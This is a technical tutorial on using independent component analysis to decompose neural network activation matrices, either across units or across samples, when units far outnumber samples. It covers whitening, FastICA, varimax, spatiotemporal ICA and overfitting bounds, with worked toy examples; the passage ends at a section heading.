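# Decomposing neural network activations across units or across samples when units far outnumber samples

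## The activation matrix and the two ways to decompose it

An artificial neural network computes its output through layers of units, and each unit takes a numerical value, its activation, on each input. To find out what a layer represents, researchers commonly record its activations on a set of inputs and arrange them in a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Each row is a sample, which is either one input or one token position within a text (a token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads in one step). Each column is a unit, which can be a neuron, a channel, or one dimension of the residual stream, the running vector that the layers of a transformer read from and add to. Single columns are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for a small number k of components that together reconstruct most of X. Each component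 has a sample profile, n numbers that give its strength on each sample, and unit weights, d numbers that give each unit's share in it.

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds such components by requiring them to be statistically independent of one another over a set of observations. Either the samples or the units of X can be the observations. If the samples are the observations, ICA looks for sample profiles that are independent over the samples. If the units are the observations, it looks for unit weights that are independent over the units. The two choices generally give different components, and the choice matters most when X is wide, with far more units than samples. The running example is a matrix of 100 samples by 4,096 units.

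A matrix small enough to print has three inputs and six units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Input 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row and every column sums to zero, so we won't need to subtract means later. The table is built from two patterns over the six units, a = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and b = (1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1). Input 1 produces a + b, input 2 produces −b, and input 3 produces −a. A good method should recover a and b from the table alone.

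### Why samples run short

Many studies have more rows than columns, since running a network on more samples takes little compute. For example, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, extracted independent components from 100,000 image patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which gives a matrix with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns, where each column is a pixel rather than a unit.

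Some research questions allow only a few inputs, though. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, searched 18 language models for language-selective units with the same localization procedure that neuroscientists use on people. Researchers who borrow a brain experiment in this way, especially to compare the network with the brain recordings, also use its stimuli, and the number of stimuli depends on how long a person can lie in a scanner. Rare behaviours also limit the number of samples. If a model does something strange on forty known prompts, there are forty samples until somebody finds more. And where an expert must label each input, the labelling budget determines n.

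X can also become wide because d grows. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) joined the outputs of all the multilayer-perceptron blocks of GPT-2 into one matrix with 9,216 columns, then ran ICA on 100 texts stacked together and on single texts. A 60-token news item, for example, gives a 60 by 9,216 matrix. The token count n also somewhat overstates the effective sample size, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and are far from independent.

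### PCA, the singular value decomposition and whitening

Nearly every ICA pipeline begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. In 1991, Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

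The singular value decomposition (SVD) delivers PCA in one formula:

X = U D Vᵀ

The columns of U are sample profiles and the columns of V are unit weights. Within each matrix, the columns are orthonormal (at right angles to each other and of length one). D is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which give the size of each component. Keeping the k components with the largest singular values gives the k-component approximation to X with the least squared error. A centred matrix with 100 rows has at most 99 components with a nonzero singular value, however many columns it has.

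The SVD of the small matrix has two components, with singular values of about 3.91 and 2.17. The first accounts for 76% of the sum of squares, and its unit weights are (0.62, 0.34, 0.06, −0.06, −0.34, −0.62). These weights are a blend of the two true patterns, roughly 0.34a + 0.28b. PCA cannot recover a and b here because it requires the sample profiles to be orthogonal, and the true ones are not. Over the three inputs, a has the profile (1, 0, −1) and b has (1, −1, 0).

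The SVD of a wide matrix can be computed from a much smaller matrix. PCA with samples as observations nominally requires the covariance matrix of the units, which has almost 17 million entries for 4,096 units. *Temporal and Spatial Independent Component Analysis for fMRI data sets* (Bordier, Dojat and Lafaye de Micheaux, 2010) avoids the corresponding matrix for brain images by using a classical result of linear algebra. If g is an eigenvector of the small matrix XXᵀ with eigenvalue σ², then Xᵀg is an eigenvector of the large matrix XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. With 100 samples, one can therefore find the eigenvectors of a 100 by 100 matrix, multiply each by Xᵀ and divide by σ to get all the eigenvectors of the large matrix that carry any variance.

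The next step, whitening, rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After an SVD, this amounts to dropping D. The whitened data are the first k columns of √n·U if samples are the observations, or of √d·V if units are. PCA can't choose among directions in whitened data, because they all have the same variance. Any rotation of whitened data is also white, and ICA chooses among those rotations. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in the standard tutorial *Independent Component Analysis*, remark that whitening solves half of the problem, since an arbitrary k by k matrix has k² free numbers and a rotation has only k(k − 1)/2, which is a single angle when k = 2.

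The rotation matters because uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. The correlation is zero, yet if the first number is 1, the second must be 0. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees makes them the corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the two coordinates become independent. The rotation leaves the covariance unchanged, so a method that uses only covariances cannot detect the difference.

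### The ICA model

The usual illustration is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In symbols,

x = As

where x holds the recorded mixtures at one moment, s the unknown sources at that moment, and A the unknown mixing matrix. ICA assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, and that they are non-Gaussian, meaning that their values do not follow the bell curve.

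The second assumption gives the method something to search for. By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of sources usually looks more Gaussian than the sources do. Excess kurtosis makes this measurable. For a variable y with mean zero and variance one it is

kurt(y) = E{y⁴} − 3

where E denotes the average. It is zero for a Gaussian, positive for distributions with heavy tails (most values near zero and a few very large) and negative for flat ones. For independent variables it adds up, and multiplying a variable by α multiplies its kurtosis, before any rescaling to unit variance, by α⁴. So if m sources each have excess kurtosis κ, a mixture in equal parts, scaled to unit variance, has only κ/m. A mixture of ten sources with an excess kurtosis of 3, the value for the Laplace distribution, comes down to 0.3.

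The small matrix shows the same effect. Over the six units, pattern a has an excess kurtosis of −2 and pattern b has one of −1.5. The two blends that PCA returned are closer to zero, at −1.09 and −0.91. If we rotate the whitened data, the magnitude of the excess kurtosis peaks exactly at a and b.

This search cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another. Two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance form a round cloud, and rotating the cloud does not change its distribution, so the original axes cannot be recovered even from unlimited data. The search still works if only one of the sources is Gaussian.

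Even when every assumption holds, the scale, sign and order of the sources remain undetermined. Doubling a source and halving its column in A leaves x unchanged, so by convention each source is scaled to unit variance. Reversing the signs of both also leaves x unchanged, as does reordering the sources together with their columns. Component 3 of one run may therefore reappear as component 17 of the next with its sign reversed, and the analyst has to match the components before judging whether the runs agree.

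A network's activations may not be linear mixtures of independent sources. If they are not, ICA still returns the most non-Gaussian directions it can find, a search statisticians call projection pursuit. These directions can be useful anyway. Ricci and colleagues note that on patches of natural images, PCA gives oscillating patterns spread over the whole patch, while ICA gives small localized edge filters much like the first-layer filters of trained vision networks. *ICA Lens* (2026) reports a link in language models between how non-Gaussian a direction is and how easily people can interpret it, but also reports that standard ICA does not work reliably on these models' activations without adjustment.

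### FastICA step by step

FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, searches for non-Gaussian directions as follows.

1. Subtract from each variable its mean over the observations.
2. Whiten the data and keep k dimensions. Call each whitened observation z.
3. Choose a random direction w of length one.
4. Project every observation onto it, y = wᵀz, and compute w⁺ = E{z g(y)} − E{g′(y)} w, where the averages run over the observations.
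5. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the old and new w lie along the same line.

The function g is the derivative of a contrast function G, the chosen measure of non-Gaussianity. If G is y⁴, the algorithm optimizes kurtosis and g is proportional to y³. Hyvärinen and Oja advise against using kurtosis in general, because a few outliers can dominate a fourth power. They recommend log cosh, which grows more slowly and whose derivative is the hyperbolic tangent. The first term in step 4 is the gradient of the average of G. The second comes from Newton's method and is why the algorithm's name includes "Fast".

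One way to find several components is to estimate them one at a time, subtracting from w after each update its projections on the directions already found. Another is to update all k directions together and then make them orthogonal with the formula W ← (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W, where the rows of W are the directions. This symmetric version gives no component priority, which avoids carrying errors from earlier components into later ones.

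The calculation can be done by hand for the small matrix, with its six units as observations and g(y) = y³. When the sources are independent, one update changes w's coordinate q along a source with kurtosis κ to κq³, before the rescaling in step 5. Cubing shrinks a small coordinate far more than a large one, so the largest coordinate soon dominates, unless its source has a much weaker kurtosis than the others. If w starts at the first principal component, 34 degrees from a, the first update brings it to within 13 degrees of a, the second to within half a degree, and the third to within a ten-thousandth of a degree. The direction at right angles to this final w gives b.

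### The two orientations

FastICA takes a list of observations, and the analyst chooses whether those are inputs or neurons. In the example of the room with two microphones, a decomposition across samples treats each unit as a microphone and the samples as the moments of the recording. A decomposition across units swaps these roles, so each sample is a microphone and the units are the moments.

| | Decomposition across samples | Decomposition across units |
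| --- | --- | --- |
| One observation | a row of X: all activations on one sample | a column of X: one unit's activations on all samples |
| Means to subtract | each unit's mean over samples | each sample's mean over units |
| What ICA makes independent | sample profiles | unit weights |
| What comes from the mixing matrix | unit weights | sample profiles |
| Observations in the running example | 100 | 4,096 |
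| Name in brain imaging | temporal ICA | spatial ICA |

Both orientations give k sample profiles and k sets of unit weights, whose products add up to the same rank-k approximation of X, apart from the difference in means. We therefore cannot use any measure of reconstruction error to choose between them.

The two decompositions rest on different assumptions about the network. Decomposing across samples requires the underlying causes to vary independently from input to input. For example, knowing whether a picture contains an animal should not help predict whether it was taken outdoors. Whether this holds depends on the inputs as much as on the network, and it fails if all the animals in the stimulus set are outdoors. Decomposing across units requires that one component's layout over the units give no information about another's. This assumption concerns individual units, so it depends on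 the axes in which the layer is recorded.

On the small matrix, the decomposition across units returns a and b, up to sign, order and scale, together with their profiles over the three inputs. The decomposition across samples does much worse because it has only three observations. Once centred and whitened in two dimensions, three points always form an equilateral triangle, whatever activations they came from. The excess kurtosis of this triangle is −1.5 in every direction, so FastICA with g(y) = y³ keeps its random starting direction, up to sign, and meets its convergence criterion after one update. Another contrast function might score some directions higher than others, but the differences would come from the triangle and not from the network. Two profiles over three samples cannot be exactly independent unless one of them is constant, because independence would require joint frequencies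 such as 1/9 or 2/9, and three samples only allow multiples of 1/3.

The setup of this comparison favours one orientation. It uses only three samples, far too few for a real analysis, and the recipe made a and b exactly independent over the units. A recipe with many rows and independent sample profiles would have favoured the other orientation.

### Finding out which orientation a study used

Readers can't tell from "we applied ICA to the activations" which decomposition was used, because authors disagree about whether observations go in the rows or columns of X. Hyvärinen and Oja put them in columns, while Bordier and colleagues put them in rows and note that this is the convention in statistics but that neuroimagers transpose the matrix. *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022) uses both conventions, and notes that its X for ICA is the transpose of its X for PCA.

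In the popular Python library scikit-learn, *sklearn.decomposition.FastICA* can compute either decomposition, depending on the orientation of its input. Its documentation specifies samples in rows and features in columns. Given X as defined here, the function decomposes across samples, returns the sample profiles, and stores the unit weights in the attribute `mixing_`. The attribute `components_` is easy to mistake for the unit weights, but it holds the unmixing operator, which computes the sources from the activations and generally differs from the unit weights. Given the transpose of X, the function decomposes across units without any warning, returns the unit weights, and stores the sample profiles in `mixing_`.

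In published work on language models, it can be hard to tell whether units or samples served as the observations. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, use ICA to test whether one model derives from another. They extract 64 components per model from ten Wikipedia passages, using what they describe as a spatial ICA variant, which should mean that units are the observations. However, their equations whiten the data over tokens and factor the result into token courses and unit maps, as one would for a decomposition across samples. The matrix sizes in the factorization do not match either, so one would have to run the code to settle the question. The 2025 paper on GPT-2 takes its networks of neurons from the mixing matrix. This suggests that tokens are the observations, since the mixing matrix holds whatever ICA did not make independent, but the paper does not state this explicitly.

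The safest way to tell which decomposition was used is to check the length of the vectors the algorithm made independent. In the running example, these vectors have 100 entries if the decomposition is across samples and 4,096 if it is across units.

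## What the algebra says about the two orientations

Both orientations start from nearly the same SVD, but each rotates a different one of its two factors. Much of their behaviour follows from this difference and can be worked out without recording any network activations.

### One SVD, two rotations

Suppose that X is centred and that we keep its k largest singular values, so X ≈ UDVᵀ, where U is now n by k and V is d by k. In a decomposition across samples, the whitened data are √n·U. ICA looks for a k by k rotation R that makes the columns of √n·UR as independent as possible over the samples. These columns are the sample profiles, and the unit weights have to be whatever restores the product:

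X ≈ (√n·UR)(VDR/√n)ᵀ

In a decomposition across units, the whitened data are √d·V, and ICA looks for a rotation Q that makes the columns of √d·VQ independent over the units. Now the sample profiles have to restore the product:

X ≈ (UDQ/√d)(√d·VQ)ᵀ

Both lines multiply out to UDVᵀ, because RRᵀ and QQᵀ are identity matrices, but they put the singular values on different sides. In each line, the singular values are in the factor that ICA did not make independent, and they generally destroy its orthogonality. With two components and a rotation R of 45 degrees, the two sets of unit weights stay at right angles if the singular values are equal. If one singular value is three times the other, the cosine between the unit weights is 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees.

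PCA does not have this problem because it does not rotate. Transposing X turns UDVᵀ into VDUᵀ, which contains the same pairs of sample profiles and unit weights.

If the singular values are all different, ICA, unlike PCA, can agree exactly across the two orientations only on components that are also principal components. Suppose both orientations return the same component from the same centred matrix, with r as its column of R and q as its column of Q. The sample profiles match only if r is proportional to Dq, and the unit weights match only if Dr is proportional to q. Together these make D²q proportional to q, so q is an eigenvector of D². Since the singular values are all different, q must lie along a coordinate axis, which makes the shared component a principal component. The two orientations can still agree approximately on other components if the singular values involved are close together.

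### Centring

The derivation assumed a single centred matrix, but the two orientations subtract different means. Decomposing across units subtracts each sample's mean, which leaves almost all of the average activation pattern in the data.

The choice of which mean to subtract can matter a lot. Suppose one of the 4,096 units stays near 50 on all 100 inputs, while every other unit fluctuates around zero with a variance of one. Subtracting each unit's mean removes the constant, but subtracting each sample's mean lowers the unit's value by only about 0.01. The unit then contributes roughly 250,000 to a total sum of squares of about 660,000. As a result, the leading component is flat across samples and has nearly all its weight on that unit. Its excess kurtosis over the units is close to 4,093, so ICA will keep it, although it carries no information about how the inputs differ.

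Double centring avoids the discrepancy. It subtracts the row and column means and adds back the grand mean, so every row and column sums to zero and both orientations start from the same SVD. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, prove that under a broad model, where the noise-free data have the form ZBYᵀ with Z holding factors over the rows and Y holding factors over the columns, double centring only subtracts each factor's own mean. They also explain that some centring is needed because independent factors with nonzero means are not orthogonal, so no rotation of orthonormal columns can produce them.

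Centring does harm when every input belongs to exactly one of several classes. The class indicators are orthogonal before centring and negatively correlated after it. They were never independent, because belonging to one class rules out the others. Rohe and Zeng prove that, in a model of social networks where each person belongs to one block, the rotation recovers the blocks if the analyst skips centring. A stimulus set of ten faces, ten tools and ten houses has the same structure.

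### The small-matrix theorem and the cost of computation

Brain researchers long preferred to decompose across units (here voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain image), partly because decomposing across time points seemed too computationally demanding. A scan has a few hundred time points and over 100,000 voxels, so the voxel covariance matrix has at least ten billion entries, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. As far as Bordier and colleagues knew in 2010, researchers had run temporal ICA only on small portions of the brain for this reason.

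They got around the problem with the theorem given earlier, which obtains the eigenvectors of the large matrix XᵀX from those of the small matrix XXᵀ. Its proof takes one line. If XXᵀg = σ²g, then multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

XᵀX(Xᵀg) = σ²(Xᵀg)

so Xᵀg is an eigenvector of the large matrix. In the running example, this yields 99 eigenvectors. The method cannot supply the other 3,997, but the data do not vary along them at all.

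Once the SVD is done, decomposing across samples takes less computation than decomposing across units. Each FastICA update averages over the observations in k dimensions, so 100 observations take about a fortieth of the work that 4,096 do. Neither is slow on a modern computer. Rohe and Zeng report that their procedure, which rotates both factors, took about two minutes on a 2017 laptop for 50 components of a sparse matrix of 300,000 newspaper articles by 102,660 words. Computing time is therefore no longer a reason to prefer one axis. Although the theorem makes temporal ICA feasible on 100 samples, it does not solve the shortage of observations.

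### What each orientation cannot detect

Suppose we rotate unit space, replacing X with XO for some d by d orthogonal matrix O. Each new "unit" is now a weighted sum of the old ones. The SVD becomes

XO ≈ UD(OᵀV)ᵀ

Rotating the data by O leaves U and D unchanged, so a decomposition across samples finds the same R and the same sample profiles. Only the unit weights change, rotating with the data. A decomposition across units, however, now uses OᵀV instead of V. If O is a random rotation, every entry of OᵀV is a sum over all 4,096 units and is usually close to Gaussian, which leaves little non-Gaussian structure for ICA to find.

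Rotating sample space has the opposite effect. In PX, where P is an n by n orthogonal matrix, each row is a weighted sum of the original samples. For example, P could replace two samples with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2. V does not change, so a decomposition across units returns the same unit weights, but the rotation mixes the sample profiles that a decomposition across samples relies on.

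Sample profiles from a decomposition across samples depend on the activations only through XXᵀ, the inner products between pairs of samples, which contain no information about the axes the layer was recorded in. This matters when testing whether units form a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that the architecture or training makes special. If a decomposition across samples gives unit weights concentrated on a few units, the search did not produce that concentration. The same finding is weaker evidence of a privileged basis when it comes from a decomposition across units, because that method searches for heavy-tailed weights.

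ICA across samples depends only on U, so it can learn nothing from a wide matrix if we keep every component. With 100 centred samples and all 99 components, UUᵀ equals the identity matrix with the same constant subtracted from every entry, whatever the activations were. Every whitened sample is then equally far from every other, just as three samples always formed an equilateral triangle. The activations can influence the rotation only if we truncate to a smaller k.

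### Two features that each orientation describes differently

A network processes four pictures: an animal outdoors, an animal indoors, a landscape without animals, and an empty room. Only four of its twelve recorded units respond.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Units 5–12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal outdoors | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Animal indoors | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
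| Landscape | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Empty room | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Let a be the pattern with +1 on unit 1 and −1 on unit 2, and b the pattern with +1 on unit 3 and −1 on unit 4. Two quite different networks could have produced this table.

**Independent features that share units.** The network represents two features, "animal" with the sample profile p = (1, 1, −1, −1) and "outdoors" with q = (1, −1, 1, −1). These features are exactly independent over the four pictures. The unit weights are 2a + b for "animal" and a + 2b for "outdoors", so each feature drives all four responsive units.

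Separate groups of units can be active together. For example, units 1 and 2 might respond to fur and units 3 and 4 to foliage. The two groups' sample profiles are (3, 1, −1, −3) and (3, −1, 1, −3), which have a correlation of 0.8.

Each method gives its own answer:

| | Sample profiles | Unit weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | p + q and p − q | a + b and a − b |
| ICA across samples | p and q | 2a + b and a + 2b |
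| ICA across units | 2p + q and p + 2q | a and b |

We can check the ICA rows with kurtosis. Over the samples, p and q have an excess kurtosis of −2, and every mixture of them is closer to zero. Over the twelve units, a and b have an excess kurtosis of 3, which falls to 0 for an equal mixture. (They are uncorrelated but not quite independent, because a unit in one group is never in the other. Exact independence would require a third of a unit to belong to both.)

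So ICA across samples is correct for the first network and ICA across units is correct for the second, but we cannot tell from the table which network we have. We would need other evidence, such as a new picture that activates units 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4. The first network could not respond that way if its features are only ever present or absent.

Deleting the eight silent units leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so ICA across samples gives the same answer as before, but ICA across units does not. The pairs of weights (a, b) for the remaining four units are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which Hyvärinen and Oja used as an example of uncorrelated but dependent variables. The independent directions are now a + b and a − b, and kurtosis-based ICA across units switches to those. Filtering out inactive units before a decomposition across units can therefore change the result. Similarly, adding inputs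 on which neither feature departs from its mean can change the result across samples, but not the result across units.

### Varimax, or keeping both rotations

Psychologists had to choose how to rotate factors long before ICA existed. They would take, say, many students' answers to many exam questions, reduce them to a few principal components, then rotate these to make them easier to interpret. The most popular rotation, varimax, dates from 1958. Statisticians objected that every rotation fits the data equally well, so the choice couldn't mean anything.

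The objection holds for Gaussian factors only. Rohe and Zeng answer it with a theorem that goes back to Maxwell: among distributions with independent coordinates, the Gaussian is the only one that looks the same after any rotation. They then show that varimax picks the right rotation if the factors are independent and leptokurtic, which means that their excess kurtosis is positive. The reason is easy to see from the criterion. When the columns of U are orthonormal, varimax amounts to choosing R to maximize

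Σ (UR)ᵢⱼ⁴

the sum of the fourth powers of all the entries. This is the kurtosis criterion again, except that it rewards only heavy tails. Bing, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax*, likewise describe the symmetric version of FastICA, when it uses kurtosis, as close to varimax.

Rohe and Zeng apply varimax to U and to V separately and keep both results. In the notation used above, this gives

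X ≈ (√n·UR) B (√d·VQ)ᵀ, with B = RᵀDQ/√(nd)

Rotating U gives the row factors and rotating V gives the column factors. The k by k matrix B, which need not be diagonal, measures how strongly each row factor is associated with each column factor. The theory's assumptions apply to each side separately, so if only the row factors are independent and leptokurtic, the theory covers only the row factors.

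For the four pictures, taking the sample profiles p and q and the unit weights a and b gives, up to scale,

B = [2 1; 1 2]

where the first row shows that "animal" goes with the first group of units at strength 2 and with the second at strength 1. Both descriptions of the network are in this formula. Multiplying B into the unit weights gives the decomposition across samples, and multiplying it into the sample profiles gives the decomposition across units. If B is diagonal, perhaps after reordering, the two orientations agree, so its off-diagonal entries are a convenient measure of how much they disagree.

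Varimax would have returned the PCA profiles p + q and p − q here instead of p and q, because p and q have negative excess kurtosis and the PCA profiles have larger fourth powers. Rohe and Zeng show that, for features that are either present or absent, varimax fails in this way if a feature is present on between about 21% and 79% of the samples. They point out that another rotation from the ICA literature would remove this restriction. Sparse features are safe with varimax, because any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has positive excess kurtosis.

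Analysts can check for a meaningful rotation by eye, using a diagnostic that the psychologist Louis Thurstone described in 1947. If we plot one column of U against another, independent sparse factors appear as streaks radiating from the origin, and a good rotation aligns the streaks with the axes. If the points form a round cloud, the plot gives no reason to prefer one rotation over another. In Rohe and Zeng's newspaper data, the streaks are clearly visible before varimax and lie along the axes afterwards. The same plot for V tests the other orientation, and the two plots need not both show streaks.

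A wide activation matrix may not meet the conditions for these guarantees. Rohe and Zeng's main theorem covers the case where n and d grow in proportion while k stays fixed, and it allows for noisy data, where U and V are estimates. Bing and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only to the global maximum of the varimax criterion, which standard algorithms are not guaranteed to reach. They offer a variant that finds one direction at a time and has its own guarantees. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that varimax needs at least roughly k² observations, which is much easier to satisfy when the observations are 4,096 units than when they are 100 samples.

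### Spatiotemporal ICA

Spatiotemporal ICA keeps the one-to-one pairing between sample profiles and unit weights that Rohe and Zeng's B loses, but it settles for partial independence on both axes. Stone, Porrill and colleagues (1999) proposed it for brain images, and a full paper followed in 2002. They objected that ordinary ICA places no constraint on the factor it doesn't make independent, so it may produce independent images with physically implausible time courses, or the reverse. The objection is fair if the independence assumption is wrong, but if the assumption is right and ICA finds the true images, the correct time courses follow automatically.

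Głąbska, Potworowski and colleagues (2014), in *Independent Components of Neural Activity Carry Information on Individual Populations*, set out all three versions starting from one truncated SVD. In the terms used here, spatiotemporal ICA looks for

X ≈ SΛTᵀ

where S holds the sample profiles, T the unit weights, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of scales. S is some k by k mixture of the columns of U, and T some k by k mixture of the columns of V. Because the product has to reproduce UDVᵀ, choosing the mixture for S and the scales in Λ fixes the mixture for T. The algorithm searches over these choices for the largest value of

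α·h(S) + (1 − α)·h(T)

where h measures independence through an entropy and α sets the weight on each axis. At α = 1 only independence over samples counts, and at α = 0 only independence over units does. The mixtures are no longer restricted to rotations, so neither side has to come out uncorrelated.

For the four pictures, one decomposition halfway between the two ICA answers has the sample profiles 1.37p + 0.37q and 0.37p + 1.37q, with unit weights that mix a and b in the same proportions. The correlation between components is 0.5 for both the profiles and the weights, instead of 0 for one and 0.8 for the other. This decomposition is wrong for both of the networks that could have produced the table. A compromise makes sense if independence holds roughly on both axes, but if it holds exactly on one, the analyst would do better to find out which.

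The analyst must also choose α and a probability distribution for each axis. For example, Głąbska and colleagues assumed a heavy-tailed distribution over space and a flat one over time.

The evidence that the trade-off helps is limited. Stone and colleagues compared four methods on a sequence of 360 brain images. Spatiotemporal ICA and spatial ICA both isolated the time course of the experiment and the matching brain area, while temporal ICA and the plain SVD did not. Stone's group later added the assumption that images have skewed distributions, as they would if activity were confined to small regions. According to the review *An Overview of ICA/BSS-Based Application to Alzheimer’s Brain Signal Processing*, on synthetic data and one visual experiment this combination outperformed PCA, either single-axis method, and spatial ICA with the same skewness assumption. The last comparison is the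 most informative because it suggests that the second axis helped beyond the skewness assumption.

The same question arises for gene expression data, with genes in place of units and cell samples in place of inputs. In *Gene expression data analysis using spatiotemporal blind source separation*, Sainlez, Absil and Teschendorff (2009) built two versions of the method, one biased towards the gene axis and the other towards the sample axis. In what they call a preliminary experiment, they found both versions useful, along with the range between them.

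Every choice of α assumes that each cause is a single sample profile multiplied by a single set of unit weights. Głąbska and colleagues tested this assumption on a simulated column of brain tissue with 3,560 cells, where they knew every population's activity. The three most robust components matched the activity of only two populations. The activity of one population, the pyramidal cells of layer 2/3, did not fit a single product of a spatial pattern and a time course, and was split between two components.

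## Statistical theory: how many observations each orientation needs

When ICA has few observations, the data can look non-Gaussian in some direction by chance. The risk depends on the number of observations, N, and the number of dimensions ICA searches, p. After the SVD, p = k in both orientations, but in the running example N is 100 when the samples are the observations and 4,096 when the units are.

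### Any pattern from pure noise

We first consider decomposing across samples without discarding any components. Pires and Branco (2019) prove in *High dimensionality* that if n points in general position have at least n − 1 variables, then for any two-dimensional arrangement of the points, some projection reproduces it up to shifting, stretching and shearing. General position means that the data matrix has the highest rank its size allows, which holds with probability one for continuous measurements.

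In one dimension, the argument is short. The columns of the centred X span every pattern over the n samples that sums to zero. So for any such pattern y, the equation Xw = y has a solution, for example

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁺y

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. The activations determine which w we need, but a suitable w exists whatever they are.

Pires and Branco demonstrate this on a dataset with 62 tissue samples and 2,000 genes. They drew an arrangement in which the 22 normal samples and the 40 tumour samples form separate groups, then computed a projection of the gene data that matched it exactly. We can learn nothing about cancer from this match, because they could have matched any other split of the 62 samples exactly too.

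One of the available patterns puts all the samples except one at the same point. If we give the exceptional sample the value n − 1 and every other sample the value −1, the excess kurtosis is

n²/(n − 1) − 6

With 100 samples, a direction that separates one sample from all the others has an excess kurtosis of about 95, the highest that 100 numbers can have. Pure noise contains 100 such directions, one for each sample, and a search for high kurtosis would end at one of them. An analyst could then easily invent an interpretation from whatever is unusual about that sample.

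Searching for low kurtosis doesn't help. In *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) prove that if n is even and the data include at least n − 1 dimensions of Gaussian noise, some direction within the noise has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, even though its true excess kurtosis is zero. A value of −2 is the lowest possible, and occurs when half the samples project to one point and half to another.

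A decomposition across units has far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. With 4,096 observations, it would need at least 4,095, but a matrix with 100 rows gives it at most 100.

### How truncation limits the damage

Keeping only k components restricts ICA to patterns that combine k columns of U. In pure noise, these columns span a random k-dimensional subspace, which generally does not contain a one-sample spike. The squared cosine between a spike and the nearest pattern in the subspace averages k/(n − 1), or about 0.1 for 10 components and 100 samples.

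From this we can estimate how much kurtosis remains available. Scaled to unit variance, the nearest pattern has a value of about √k on the chosen observation, while its other values look roughly Gaussian with a variance of 1 − k/N. The excess kurtosis is therefore about

k²/N + 3(1 − k/N)² − 3

where the first term comes from the chosen observation alone.

| Components kept | Excess kurtosis over 100 samples | Excess kurtosis over 4,096 units |
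| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 22.8 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 |

These figures are for a typical observation, but a search can pick the most favourable one. With 10 components, the most favourable of 100 samples usually gives an excess kurtosis above 3, the value for a Laplace source, while the most favourable of 4,096 units gives only about 0.2. A full search can do somewhat better than either figure because it isn't limited to targeting a single observation.

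*On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) gives a more general bound, for any shape of distribution, on the largest gap between the observed and true cumulative distributions of a projection. For a projection chosen without looking at the data, this gap is on average at most of order 1/√N. For the worst projection in p dimensions, the bound rises to order √(p/N). With p = k = 10 components, √(p/N) is 0.32 across samples and 0.05 across units. Overfitting therefore depends on k/n in a decomposition across samples and on k/d in a decomposition across units.

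Grozavescu and Girolami obtain a similar bound for kurtosis, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters less in large samples. Their bound depends on the number of dimensions searched, not the number originally recorded. But it assumes that the analyst fixed the subspace in advance, whereas PCA chooses it from the same data.

Pires and Branco's simulations of outlier detection also show the benefit of truncation. They generated Gaussian data with 40 samples and 2,000 variables, on which a correctly calibrated method should flag about one sample. Two methods that search all 39 available dimensions flagged medians of 12 and 17 samples. Two related methods that first reduce the data with PCA each flagged 2.

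Truncation does not remove every spurious pattern. When Pires and Branco used only 10 randomly chosen genes from the tissue data, they could no longer match the target arrangement exactly, but its two groups were still noticeable. Some of that separation may have been real, since normal and tumour tissue do differ.

A layer's known layout can also help reduce the search. Radojicic, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Kurtosis-Based Projection Pursuit for Matrix-Valued Data*, consider observations that are matrices, such as a 64 by 64 slice of a brain image. They restrict each projection to one set of weights for the rows and another for the columns, which leaves 126 free numbers instead of 4,095. One could do the same for a convolutional layer with 64 channels at 64 positions. The restriction helps only if each weight in a component is the product of a row weight and a column weight.

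### Most directions look Gaussian, but ICA looks for the exceptions

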